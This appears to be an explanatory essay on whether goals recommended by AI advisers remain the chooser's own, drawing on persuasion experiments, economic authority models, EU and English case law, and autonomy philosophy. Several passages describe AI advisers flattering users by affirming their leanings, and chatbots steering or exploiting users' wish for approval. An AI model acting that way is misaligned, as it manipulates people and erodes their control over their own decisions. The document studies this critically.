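An AI system that only advises may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.8 with AI advice, £28.3 with human advice and £30.4 with none, and differences of that size could be due to chance. But the evidence that AI advice had no effect is weak, because the data were only 2.4 times as likely if it had no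 effect as if it had one. Participants found the AI advisers much more convincing than the human ones, so finding an adviser convincing doesn't show that the advice changed someone's decision.

The most important of the many differences between the two donation experiments is probably the instructions. Hackenburg's AI system was told to raise money, while Maier's was told only to discuss the decision. A principal who asks a chatbot for an aim is usually closer to the second situation, so the 13 points are better evidence of what an AI system can do than of what it typically does. The flat average in the second experiment doesn't rule out an effect on individuals, because an adviser that confirms whatever each person was leaning towards could make many people firmer in their choices without changing the average.

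### Goals the principal might have reached anyway

A student whose chatbot suggests medicine in March might have chosen it on her own in September. If so, the advice changed her goal for those six months, and its only effect after that was the head start. Any claim about influence therefore needs a date, and the most useful one is when the person starts committing money or years to the goal.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems' persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. But a decision made in the meantime doesn't fade with the opinion behind it. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI system had no detectable effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first. Similarly, if a board commits five years of spending because of a temporary shift in opinion, the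 commitment won't necessarily end when opinion shifts back.

Two advisers who recommend the same goal cause a different problem. Suppose that a consultant had also told the hospital board to keep people out of hospital. If the comparison removes only one adviser, the board still adopts the aim because of the other. Neither adviser then seems to have made any difference, which is absurd if the board would have kept waiting times as its goal without advice from either. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. The comparison has to remove both recommendations together, so that it measures how far the goal depended on outside advice as a whole. There may be no good way to divide that influence between the two advisers, but the board doesn't need one to learn whether the aim came from its own deliberation. It should check that the advisers really were separate, since the consultant may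 have put the question to the same AI system, and AI systems can give many organisations much the same strategic advice.

An adviser may also echo a person's hint. Most AI advisers in the lottery experiment (87%) affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The AI advisers that named a sum suggested £36.7 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. But when Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so the participants had changed the adviser's answer in conversation. If someone hints at an aim and then adopts it when the adviser recommends it, the aim is still largely their own.

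Advice that echoes a person's own wish could still matter if the approval turned a passing wish into a commitment. In the lottery experiment, donations were similar whether people had an AI adviser, which usually affirmed them, or a human adviser, who affirmed them about half the time. This is weak evidence that approval often doesn't have that effect. The hospital adviser probably wasn't echoing the chair, because the adviser never saw the chair's note and proposed a different aim.

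### What a judge can do without a control group

The most useful evidence is still a dated statement of aims from before the chat. With or without one, a judge can put the same question to a second AI system, giving it the same background information but not the first system's answer.

There is good evidence that asking again, or asking another system, may produce a different answer. ChatGPT contradicted itself on the trolley problem, and the two pension portfolios came from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had received identical data. Each version's answers also varied. When Choi and colleagues sent each version the same request 100 times, the most common portfolio came up 32 times from one and 16 times from the other. If a second system tells the hospital to cut waiting times instead, the board's aim may have depended on which chatbot the chair opened. Agreement between systems is harder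 to interpret, because the aim may be the obvious one for that hospital or the systems may have learned from much the same text. Either way, agreement doesn't show what the board would have chosen by itself. The check also works best early, because developers change their systems. By the time of the 2025 trolley paper, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the dilemma, so nobody could have reproduced the original advice by asking again.

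A judge can also ask for the best case for the rejected aim. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues similarly advised users to ask the chatbot for alternative arguments, but they did not test this. People seem willing to hear such arguments. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants chose among advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. They most often chose (40%) an adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but reached the opposite decision from the one those values favoured.

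Asking an AI system to argue for shorter waits isn't a neutral test, because it gives the board more advice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI system's counterarguments. The experiment didn't test human counterarguments, which might have worked as well. If the members switch back to shorter waits, they held the newer aim lightly, but choosing shorter waits last doesn't make that aim more their own. If they keep the newer aim after a strong case against it, that is some evidence that they don't simply take the latest recommendation. The cases for the two aims should be about equally long and make a similar number of claims, because persuasion closely followed the number of claims in Hackenburg's experiments.

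The members also need a way to say that they haven't decided. One of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) had 876 participants, and those who saw AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgment. They also answered fewer questions correctly, by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and 13 when something was. Without its adviser, the hospital board might have left the question open for another month instead of choosing a rival aim.

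A board that hasn't yet voted can go further and try the opposite-advice design on itself. Before the meeting, some members, chosen by lot, read only the case for shorter waits, and the rest read only the case for keeping people out of hospital. Each member then writes down a preference before talking to the others. Nine people are too few to reveal a modest effect, but an extreme result would be evidence that the papers influenced them. If the two aims were equally popular and the papers had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 512 chance that all nine members would prefer the aim they had read about.

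## Asking who could have decided otherwise

The hospital board may still have been in charge of its aim even if the AI's advice changed that aim. The members had the right to reject the proposal, and two of them voted to do so. But a right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know what else they could choose, so anyone judging whose aim it was also has to ask what the members could have done in practice.

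Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) presents the standard economic model of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them. A minister who says that software only advises and that the final decision is his is likewise describing formal authority.

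Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap to differences in knowledge. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she has little reason to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

### How the model works

The model has a principal and an agent, who recommends a project to her. The agent can stand for an adviser. The decision then goes through four steps:

1. There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look alike. Each party would find at least one of them so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing.
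2. The principal and the adviser study the projects separately. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser does so with probability e.
3. If the adviser has learned anything, it recommends the project it likes best.
4. A principal who has learned the values picks her own favourite, whatever the adviser recommends. A principal who hasn't learned them accepts the recommendation, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

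The adviser therefore has real authority when it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The table gives this probability for an adviser that is informed 90% of the time.

| Who has learned the values | Whose choice prevails | E = 0.3 | E = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the adviser | The principal's | 30% | 10% |
| Only the adviser | The adviser's | 63% | 81% |
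| Neither | Nobody's | 7% | 9% |

With E = 0.3, the adviser effectively makes 63% of the decisions without having the right to make any. If easy access to advice leads the principal to study less, and E falls to 0.1, the adviser's share rises to 81%.

How much this costs the principal depends on how far the two parties' interests agree. Let B be what she gains from her own favourite project. If the adviser's favourite goes ahead instead, she can expect αB, where α is between 0 and 1. The adviser similarly gains b from its own favourite and expects βb from hers. Their payoffs are then

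principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of studying

adviser: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of studying

Suppose α is 0.8. When E falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the principal's payoff before costs falls by only 7%, from 0.804B to 0.748B. She may save more than that by studying less. If α is 0.5, the same change reduces her payoff before costs by 18%. A principal can give up most of her decisions and hardly notice if the adviser wants much the same things.

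The model also explains why E might fall. A better-informed adviser gives the principal less reason to find things out for herself, even if she is neither lazy nor deceived. She studies until the benefit of a little more study only just justifies the effort, and that benefit is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With α at 0.8, (1 − αe)B is 0.6B when the adviser is informed half of the time and 0.28B when it is informed 90% of the time.

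An AI adviser doesn't fit every part of the model. Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates, who gain perks and career prospects from their favourite projects and need to be motivated to study the options. A chatbot has no career, and its "favourite" is whatever its training and instructions lead it to recommend. But the share (1 − E)e doesn't depend on the adviser's reasons for a recommendation, and a chatbot can give an informed-looking answer to almost any question within seconds.

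### What the board members had read

What the members had read before voting is better evidence of whether they could have decided otherwise than the 7–2 result. Suppose three of the nine had studied the hospital's own figures on admissions and waiting times, and two of those three voted against the new aim. The other six had read only the adviser's case for it, and all six voted in favour. Their votes were enough to pass the aim, which needed only five. In the model's terms, the adviser had real authority over the aim without having a vote.

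Unlike the other six, the seventh member who voted in favour had studied the figures and could have chosen another aim, so agreeing with the adviser was still that member's own decision. If all seven had done the same reading, the count would still have been 7–2, but the board would have had real authority.

The adviser's case might have been entirely accurate. Aghion and Tirole allow for recommendations that the principal can check at no cost, and she still follows them if she has learned nothing else. By checking, she learns what the recommended project is worth to her, but not whether another would be worth more. Similarly, readers of a board paper with correct figures for one aim learn nothing from it about the other aims.

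The discussion at the meeting may have changed who was informed. When several partners share a project's returns, Aghion and Tirole count them all as informed if any one of them is. This is reasonable for partners who want the same thing, since the one who knows can tell the rest. If the two dissenters explained what they had found and the other members weighed it, the six were no longer uninformed when they voted. If the dissenters spoke for two minutes at the end of a long agenda, the six were probably still uninformed. The meeting's minutes may show which happened.

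A large board may be no better informed than a single chair. Each member gets only a fraction of the benefit of studying a matter and can hope that someone else will do it. Under one common assumption about the cost of study, Aghion and Tirole find that adding members makes the group less likely to be informed. Urgency and having too many matters to decide have a similar effect. They also point out that outside examiners who get involved only when a thesis arrives usually have to accept it. Board members who start thinking about the hospital's aim only when the adviser's paper reaches them are in much the same position.

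The board did change the adviser's 50% for community care to 44%. If someone at the meeting knew the budget well enough to see that 50% was too much, the board had real authority over the figure. But it may have trimmed the figure only to show its independence, which requires no knowledge of the budget. Either way, the change doesn't show that the board could have chosen a different aim.

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to measure real authority, including counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that subordinates who expect a refusal won't make the proposal, so a superior with real authority may still have a low count. Counting is even less useful when an AI adviser adapts to whatever the user seems to want, and it is impossible for a goal that a board sets once every five years. A judge can instead ask each board member to name the best rival goal and give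 the strongest reason for it. Members who can't do this probably had no real alternative to the adviser's goal.

The power to change a goal later matters, but it can weaken over time. In one version of the model, the principal lets the agent start a project and can stop it afterwards, but stopping it lowers her payoff. She stops it only if the project is worse than her alternative by more than that reduction. At the hospital, dropping the aim after a month might mean rewriting a document. After three years it might mean dismissing community nurses and reopening wards, so the board could still have the formal right to drop the aim but little practical ability to do so.

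Even members who know little can use their formal authority to learn more. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which an uninformed principal refuses to approve any project until the agent shows that it isn't the one that would harm her. A board could similarly refuse to vote until it has seen a full case for at least one other aim.

### Why preferences are the model's weak point

The principal in this model always has definite preferences but may not know which project will satisfy them best, and "learning" means finding that out. The model fits the pump maker choosing between India and Brazil, because the directors can compare both countries by foreign sales. It fits the choice of a top-level goal much less well, because the goal is itself the standard of comparison. The hospital's figures can show how many admissions a new clinic would prevent, but not how many prevented admissions would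 justify making someone wait an extra month for a new hip.

Part of the board's choice is still factual. The members presumably value both aims for the sake of patients' health, and they could find out which would prevent more deaths. For that part, it makes sense to ask who was informed. But they also have to decide whether frail people at home or people waiting for surgery should come first, and that question may have no answer anyone could look up.

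The model can also be misleading if the advice changes what the principal wants. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, though they mention that a principal could raise it by recruiting and training employees who share her interests. An AI adviser could raise it by changing the principal's interests instead. Suppose the members start with α = 0.5, and the adviser persuades them to value exactly what it recommends, so that α becomes 1. In the model, they now lose nothing by approving its proposal without checking, because the proposal is perfect by their new preferences, even though the adviser has gained more influence over them.

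For a top-level goal, being able to decide otherwise therefore requires more than knowing the facts. The board members need to know of another aim and the reasons for it, and be able to adopt it without giving up more than they would accept. The chair's note contained such an aim. If the chair showed the note to the board, the members had a choice between two aims. If not, they may have been choosing between the adviser's aim and none, which is exactly the situation in which an uninformed principal in the model accepts the proposal.

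### Models with an AI system in them

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an employer who has both a human employee and an AI system and gives one of them the right to decide. The AI finds the employer's favourite project with a fixed probability and at no extra cost, while the employee has to make an effort to learn anything. Athey and colleagues show that the employee's effort falls as the AI improves, and they ask whether people will "fall asleep at the wheel".

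The version in which the employee keeps the right to decide resembles a person consulting an AI adviser. Let q be the probability that the AI finds a project to recommend, and let β again measure how much its recommendation is worth to the human. With the simplest effort cost in the paper, the human becomes informed with probability 1 − βq. The AI's recommendation prevails when the human is uninformed and the AI has found a project, so its share of the decisions is βq × q, or βq².

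Suppose β is 0.8. If the AI finds a recommendation half the time (q = 0.5), it decides 20% of cases and the human decides 60%. If q rises to 0.9, the AI decides 65% and the human 28%. The human has the same formal authority in both cases. The AI's share more than triples because it finds recommendations more often and the human, as a result, knows less.

Athey and colleagues find that this loss of effort can make a better AI worse for the employer. In the version where the AI has the right to decide and the employee wants exactly what the employer wants, the employer's payoff is B with no AI, 0.75B with an AI that succeeds half of the time, and B again with a perfect one, provided effort is equally burdensome in each case. An employer may therefore prefer an AI that is less reliable than the technology allows, or even a biased one that employees are keen not to rely on. A board can more simply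 hold back the adviser's proposal until the members have done their own reading.

This model doesn't explain where the employer's preferences come from, because the AI is assumed to recommend what the employer already wants. It is also theoretical, and the exact percentages depend on the chosen effort cost.

Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, asks how much formal authority an AI would need if it set an organisation's strategy. The strategist in his model can affect a decision by control, making it directly, or by influence, announcing a view that the responsible manager follows with probability ρ. As ρ approaches 1, control adds less because the manager is more likely to follow the strategist's recommendation anyway.

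Gans assumes that AI systems are most convincing where data is plentiful. In his example of improving a supply chain, managers follow the AI with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.7 for a human strategist. For entering a new market, which relies more on judgment, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8. He chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and calls the paper a thought experiment. They lead to his main conclusion, that an AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. For such decisions, he suggests that the AI should work mainly through influence while humans keep formal control for accountability.

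This may be a sensible way to run a company, but it makes formal control a poor sign of who sets the goals. An adviser that people nearly always follow doesn't need a vote to set them. It would be wrong to reassure the hospital's patients that the AI "only advises" if the board adopts almost everything the AI recommends.

In the trolley experiments, people followed ChatGPT's moral advice even when it gave no argument. This counts against the assumption that top-level goals are safer because choosing them takes judgment, which is where Gans expects people to be harder to convince.

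### A credit score that counts as the decision

These models work with probabilities, but judges have to rule on whether the person with the right to decide actually did so in a particular case. Judges have developed several tests for this, but none for AI advice about goals.

The most relevant recent case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

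The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the score was only advice to the lender, the article might not apply to SCHUFA.

The CJEU held that producing the score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The judges also noted that if producing the score were not a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

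The banks kept their formal authority, and any of them could have lent the woman money. The judges looked at what banks normally did with a low score, which is close to asking who had real authority. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner commented on what it meant for AI. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that he compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often do the preparatory work for decisions.

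The EU has been considering changes to Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions under the European Commission's proposal. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a compromise between member states, keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. On 10 November, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as proposals, so the rule that the judges interpreted had not yet changed.

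The legal rule itself hardly applies to top-level goals. It protects people from decisions that others make about them using their personal data. A student who asks a chatbot about careers is deciding for herself, and the hospital board's aim isn't a decision about any one person.

The reasoning carries over better because, under it, advice counts as the decision when the person with the right to decide nearly always follows it. But judges could see how banks responded to thousands of low scores, whereas a board may choose a five-year aim only once with a given adviser. The closest evidence available is the board's record on the adviser's other proposals. If the board has adopted nineteen of the last twenty without changes, its claim that it could have said no is as weak as the same claim would be from the banks.

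### Undue influence and independent advice

English judges have a much older doctrine for people who agreed to something under another person's influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a Protestant sisterhood and vowed poverty and obedience. Its rules forbade her to seek advice from outsiders without the superior's permission. She gave the superior most of her fortune, left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for what remained of it. The Court of Appeal found no deception and accepted that she had known what she was doing. It still held that she had made the gifts under an influence she wasn't free to resist, which would have entitled her to recover the unspent money. She lost because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue, although she was free to take advice during that time.

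The House of Lords restated the test for undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), a group of appeals mostly about wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. A court can infer undue influence if one person placed trust and confidence in another and the resulting transaction calls for an explanation. The other side then has to show that the person who placed the trust acted freely.

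Independent advice is the usual way to show this. In the wives' cases, the judges said a solicitor should meet the wife without her husband, explain the documents and the risks in plain language, and make clear that she has a choice. They also warned that such advice isn't always enough, because a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence.

A court wouldn't set aside a career choice or a hospital's strategy on this ground. The doctrine applies to gifts, contracts and other transactions, usually ones that benefited the person who exerted the influence. An AI adviser gains nothing itself, but its developer might if the recommended aim required buying more of the developer's software.

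The two-part test is still useful for judging goals. Trust alone proves nothing, because people have to trust most of their advisers. It becomes suspicious when the person's earlier concerns don't easily explain the result. If a student who has always fainted at the sight of blood decides on surgery after a week of conversations with a chatbot, her choice needs an explanation. The hospital's new aim needs little explanation, since many hospitals would like fewer admissions. More than doubling the chair's 20% for community care needs a better explanation, which may be in the budget papers.

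The remedy carries over to a board, but the independent adviser also has to discuss the rival aims themselves, including the one the members held before. The adviser should not have helped to write the proposal, should speak to the members without its author, and should explain what they would be giving up. Another chatbot may not be independent enough. The aims need discussing because a solicitor helps most when a client's own wishes are unchanged and someone is pressing her to act against them. If the AI's advice has changed what the board members want, they can hear all the risks of the new aim and sincerely reply that the risks are worth taking.

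### Deciding at another's dictation

Public authorities face a stricter rule, because Parliament gives a power to a particular person or body and expects them to use it themselves. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to extract sand and gravel from good farmland. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. He dismissed the appeal because his policy was not to release such land for mineral working if the Minister of Agriculture objected, as that minister did here.

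The High Court quashed the decision. The Minister of Housing was entitled to have a policy, to consult the Minister of Agriculture and to give his views great weight. But he had treated his colleague's objection as conclusive, so the Minister of Agriculture had effectively decided an appeal that the law had entrusted to the Minister of Housing. The test is whether the person with the power was still willing to reach a different conclusion after considering the case.

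This test carries over to top-level goals better than the other two legal tests. It directly addresses who made the decision, and it doesn't require personal data, a suspicious transaction or an adviser who gains from the outcome. It also allows for heavy reliance on experts. A public hospital's board would clearly fail if it had decided in advance to adopt whatever aim the AI proposed. The change from 50% to 44% is some evidence that the board had made no such commitment.

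The test's weakness is that it depends on what the decision-maker reveals. The Minister of Housing lost because his decision letter set out his policy of deferring to his colleague. A board that always follows its AI adviser is unlikely to write this down, and its minutes will usually record that the members "considered" the proposal. Judges are also reluctant to ask how carefully members considered it. The six members who had read only the adviser's case could therefore pass the *Lavender* test if they listened to the discussion with an open mind, even though they knew of no other aim they might have chosen.

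## Asking whether the person endorses the goal, and for whose reasons

The six board members who had read only the adviser's case had little chance of choosing another aim, but they may still be glad they chose this one. People often come to value a profession or town they more or less fell into, and nobody tells them it isn't really theirs. Many philosophers would therefore ask whether the members endorse the aim now. Endorsing a goal means accepting it as one's own after reflecting on it. This takes more than voting for the goal or feeling that it is "mine", which psychologists measure by questionnaire.

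### Wanting to have the goal

The best-known version of this idea comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire, and it is a "second-order volition" if the person wants that first-order desire to move them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, his will isn't the one he wants, according to a course page from Pomona College.

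A student who wants to be a doctor, and wants that ambition to guide her life, passes Frankfurt's test. Whether the ambition came from a teacher, a novel or a chatbot doesn't matter, because the test depends only on how her desires are structured now.

A goal can fail this test, because people can act without any second-order volition. Frankfurt calls someone who has none at all a wanton. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the term to single actions that don't result from a second-order volition. A board member who liked the adviser's aim on reading it, and voted for it without considering whether to let it guide them for five years, acted wantonly in this sense.

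The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two main objections. One is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. It could mean admitting that the desire is part of oneself, which an unwilling addict can also do, or it could mean approving of the desire, which is too strict a test. A surgeon may wish she didn't work mostly for admiration, but the ambition is still hers.

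The other objection is that an adviser that can give someone a desire may also be able to give them the second-order desire that approves of it. Checking that approval would take a third-order desire, which would need checking in turn. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments", and then to their "satisfaction" with their motives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. Satisfaction here means that the person feels no restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, but a persuasive adviser may be very good at removing those feelings.

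### How the endorsement came about

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), discusses a further condition, which he calls procedural independence. The person's endorsement must be free of influences that subvert their ability to reflect, such as hypnosis and manipulation. This excludes the endorsement of a hypnotised person who is content with an implanted wish. But applying the condition requires a way to tell influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it, and disputes over AI advice are usually about which kind of influence it is.

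John Christman moves the question to the person concerned. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposes that a desire is someone's own if three conditions hold:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Their lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

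He later replaced resistance with alienation. In this version, a goal is a person's own if learning how they came to hold it wouldn't lead them to feel and judge that it has no place in their life. The surgeon's goal passes, since she can regret her love of admiration without disowning her career. The test is also practical, because someone can tell a person the history of a goal and ask whether they reject it.

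Some philosophers think that no test of this kind is strict enough, because people also need to be free of other people's control while they form their desires. Suppose someone decides, after careful thought, to let a chatbot set all her goals from now on. By Christman's test, the later goals could be hers, because she knows where they come from and doesn't mind. On the stricter view, they are not hers, however freely she made the original choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the stricter view would count a way of life as autonomous only if the theorist finds it acceptable. For example, a nun who freely vows obedience would not count as autonomous, and neither would the person who follows the chatbot.

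### Sour grapes and a brainwashed philosopher

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster describes what he calls adaptive preferences. People stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a chatbot tells a student, accurately, that her grades are too low for medical school, and within a month she believes that she never much wanted to be a doctor. She endorses her new plan to become a pharmacist, and nobody has manipulated her. She might even pass Christman's test, if she learns how her preference changed and doesn't mind.

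A judge can check for this by asking what she would want if the obstacle disappeared. If she would accept a place at medical school tomorrow, pharmacy is her plan for living with a disappointment, and medicine is still the goal. The hospital board may have given up on shorter waits because it couldn't recruit surgeons. If so, someone should ask the members which aim they would choose if it could. (People can also change their minds for good after trying the alternative, so keeping the new preference is not proof of self-deception.)

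Alfred Mele's best-known case, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is harder. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after years of reflection, she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is equally gifted but also values other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers erase her competing values overnight and give her Ann's. Beth then examines her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly.

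Frankfurt's test doesn't distinguish Beth from Ann, but Dworkin's does, because the brainwashing subverted Beth's reflection. Christman's test gives an uncertain answer. If Beth learns what the dean did, she may say it was the best thing that ever happened to her, because she is judging it by the values he installed. One could answer that those values inhibit her reflection, but she seems to reason as well as Ann does. According to Mele, the two differ because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, whereas Ann used hers to become who she is.

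Derk Pereboom uses four cases in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) to argue that this contrast matters little. In the first, neuroscientists control Professor Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, and he commits a murder that he fully endorses. In the second, they only programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his home and community trained him strictly in selfishness. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that would make Plum responsible in one and not in the other. He concludes that Plum isn't morally responsible in any of them.

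Pereboom is writing about blame, not about whose goal something is. If his argument also applies to goals, it is too broad to be useful here. It would mean that the chair's wish for shorter waits was no more the chair's own than the adviser's aim was, since earlier causes produced both. Critics reason in the opposite direction. They start with the ordinary person, who does seem responsible, and conclude that some manipulated people are responsible too.

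### Goals that come from parents and teachers

Pereboom's third case is uncomfortable because it resembles everyone's childhood. People get their aims from parents, teachers, friends and books they mostly didn't choose. If we ruled out every goal that came from outside, hardly anyone would have goals of their own.

This is the strongest reply to the view that an AI-proposed goal can't be a person's own, and philosophers of autonomy widely accept its premise. Baumann (2008) observes that many recent accounts recognise the social side of autonomy, and that even those that don't are compatible in principle with the view that people form their identities in relationships. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* concludes that autonomy requires people to be able to assess their values critically, but not to be the ultimate source of them. A workable standard must also be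 one that most adults can meet.

The reply succeeds against any objection based only on where a goal came from. The hospital's aim is no less the board's because the adviser thought of it. But the dean and Beth's teachers were all outside sources, so what matters is whether the influence worked through her judgment or bypassed it. Time also matters, because a student whose teacher suggests medicine has years to test the idea against chemistry lessons, hospital visits and the opinions of people who disagree, while a board that votes on a chatbot's proposal at the next meeting has much less.

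### Persuasion and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in digital technology. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, while manipulation intentionally and covertly influences their decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. People who discover they were manipulated typically feel used, which is roughly the reaction Christman's test is meant to detect.

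This definition requires intent, which is a problem when the adviser is an AI. If a company instructs its chatbot to steer users towards its own products, that is ordinary manipulation by the company. But a developer may also train a model on users' ratings and unintentionally get one that exploits users' wish for approval. The definition excludes this second case, even though it serves the user's judgment no better than the first. For judging whose goal it is, the effect on the principal's reflection matters more than anyone's motive.

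Several features of the adviser can change that effect, including whether the principal knows its instructions. Knowing only that the adviser is an AI seems to give little protection. In experiments described below, people who knew this were influenced as much as people who believed a human had written the same words. Without a label, people may not even know that the advice comes from an AI. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who tried to tell AI-written justifications from human ones did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

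Another feature is how much the adviser knows about the person. Good teachers tailor their advice, but tailoring becomes manipulative when an adviser learns that a student fears disappointing her father and uses that fear to recommend studying medicine. The evidence on how much tailoring increases persuasion is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe one earlier study in which personalising political arguments added little, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive. In their own experiment, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and others had neither. Several changes over the week, including how close people felt to the chatbot, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Someone who has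 talked to the same adviser every day for a year may therefore need more caution than someone whose adviser has read a long profile.

The content of the advice also matters. An adviser that gives reasons people can check, and mentions who would lose out from the goal, gives them more to base their own judgment on than one that offers only a confident conclusion, though they still have to use that information.

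### When the adviser wrote the reasons

When the adviser has also justified the goal, asking someone for their reasons is a poor way to find out whether their own judgment was involved. A board member who is asked why the hospital should keep people out of hospital may repeat the reasons given in the adviser's paper.

Deferring to an adviser isn't always a fault. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes it from weighing the adviser's reasons. People defer when they accept a claim because the adviser said it, as most people do when a physicist tells them about exotic states of matter. They weigh reasons when they judge them for themselves. If a friend points out that you need a bicycle only for a flat ride to work, you can see that an expensive mountain bike is a mistake, whatever you think of the friend. A reason you have weighed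 this way becomes yours, even though someone else thought of it. The hospital board can sensibly defer on how many admissions a clinic would prevent, but if it also defers on whether frail people at home should come before people waiting for surgery, it has let the adviser choose the goal.

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments in the UK to see which of these two things people do. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the considerate one).

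In the first experiment, 189 people read AI-written advice that the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read considerate advice, and the supposed author made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out an adviser that was either helpful or useless. The useless one recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People who tried the useless adviser rated it much lower, but when it later gave sensible advice on a dilemma, they moved about as far towards that advice as people who had tried the helpful one.

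The third experiment varied the reasons. All 663 participants answered a dilemma, used a helpful adviser for a while, and then saw it recommend the selfish option.

| What accompanied the recommendation | How answers changed |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | More selfish, with no reliable difference from giving no reasons |
| No reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma | About 7 points more selfish |
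| Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price | About 7 points more considerate |

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it. They advise caution about the backlash against absurd reasons, which they had not predicted. The finding about good reasons also needs caution. Going by the reported averages, good reasons moved people about 3 points further than no reasons did, a gap too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Participants also already knew the main reason for selling the laptop online, which is the extra $100. Reasons might matter more for a goal whose merits are less obvious.

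Still, the result agrees with the trolley experiment, in which ChatGPT's advice worked as well without an argument as with one. *Justification optional*, the 2026 journal article on that experiment, adds that the same was true when people believed the advice came from a human moral adviser. This kind of deference is therefore not unique to AI.

People also describe their own reasoning unreliably. In the laptop study, participants who saw good reasons were more likely than the others to say that the advice had made them rethink, although the experiment found no evidence that it had moved them further. Most participants said that the adviser hadn't affected their answer. A board member who sincerely says "the arguments convinced me" may have been convinced by the recommendation itself.

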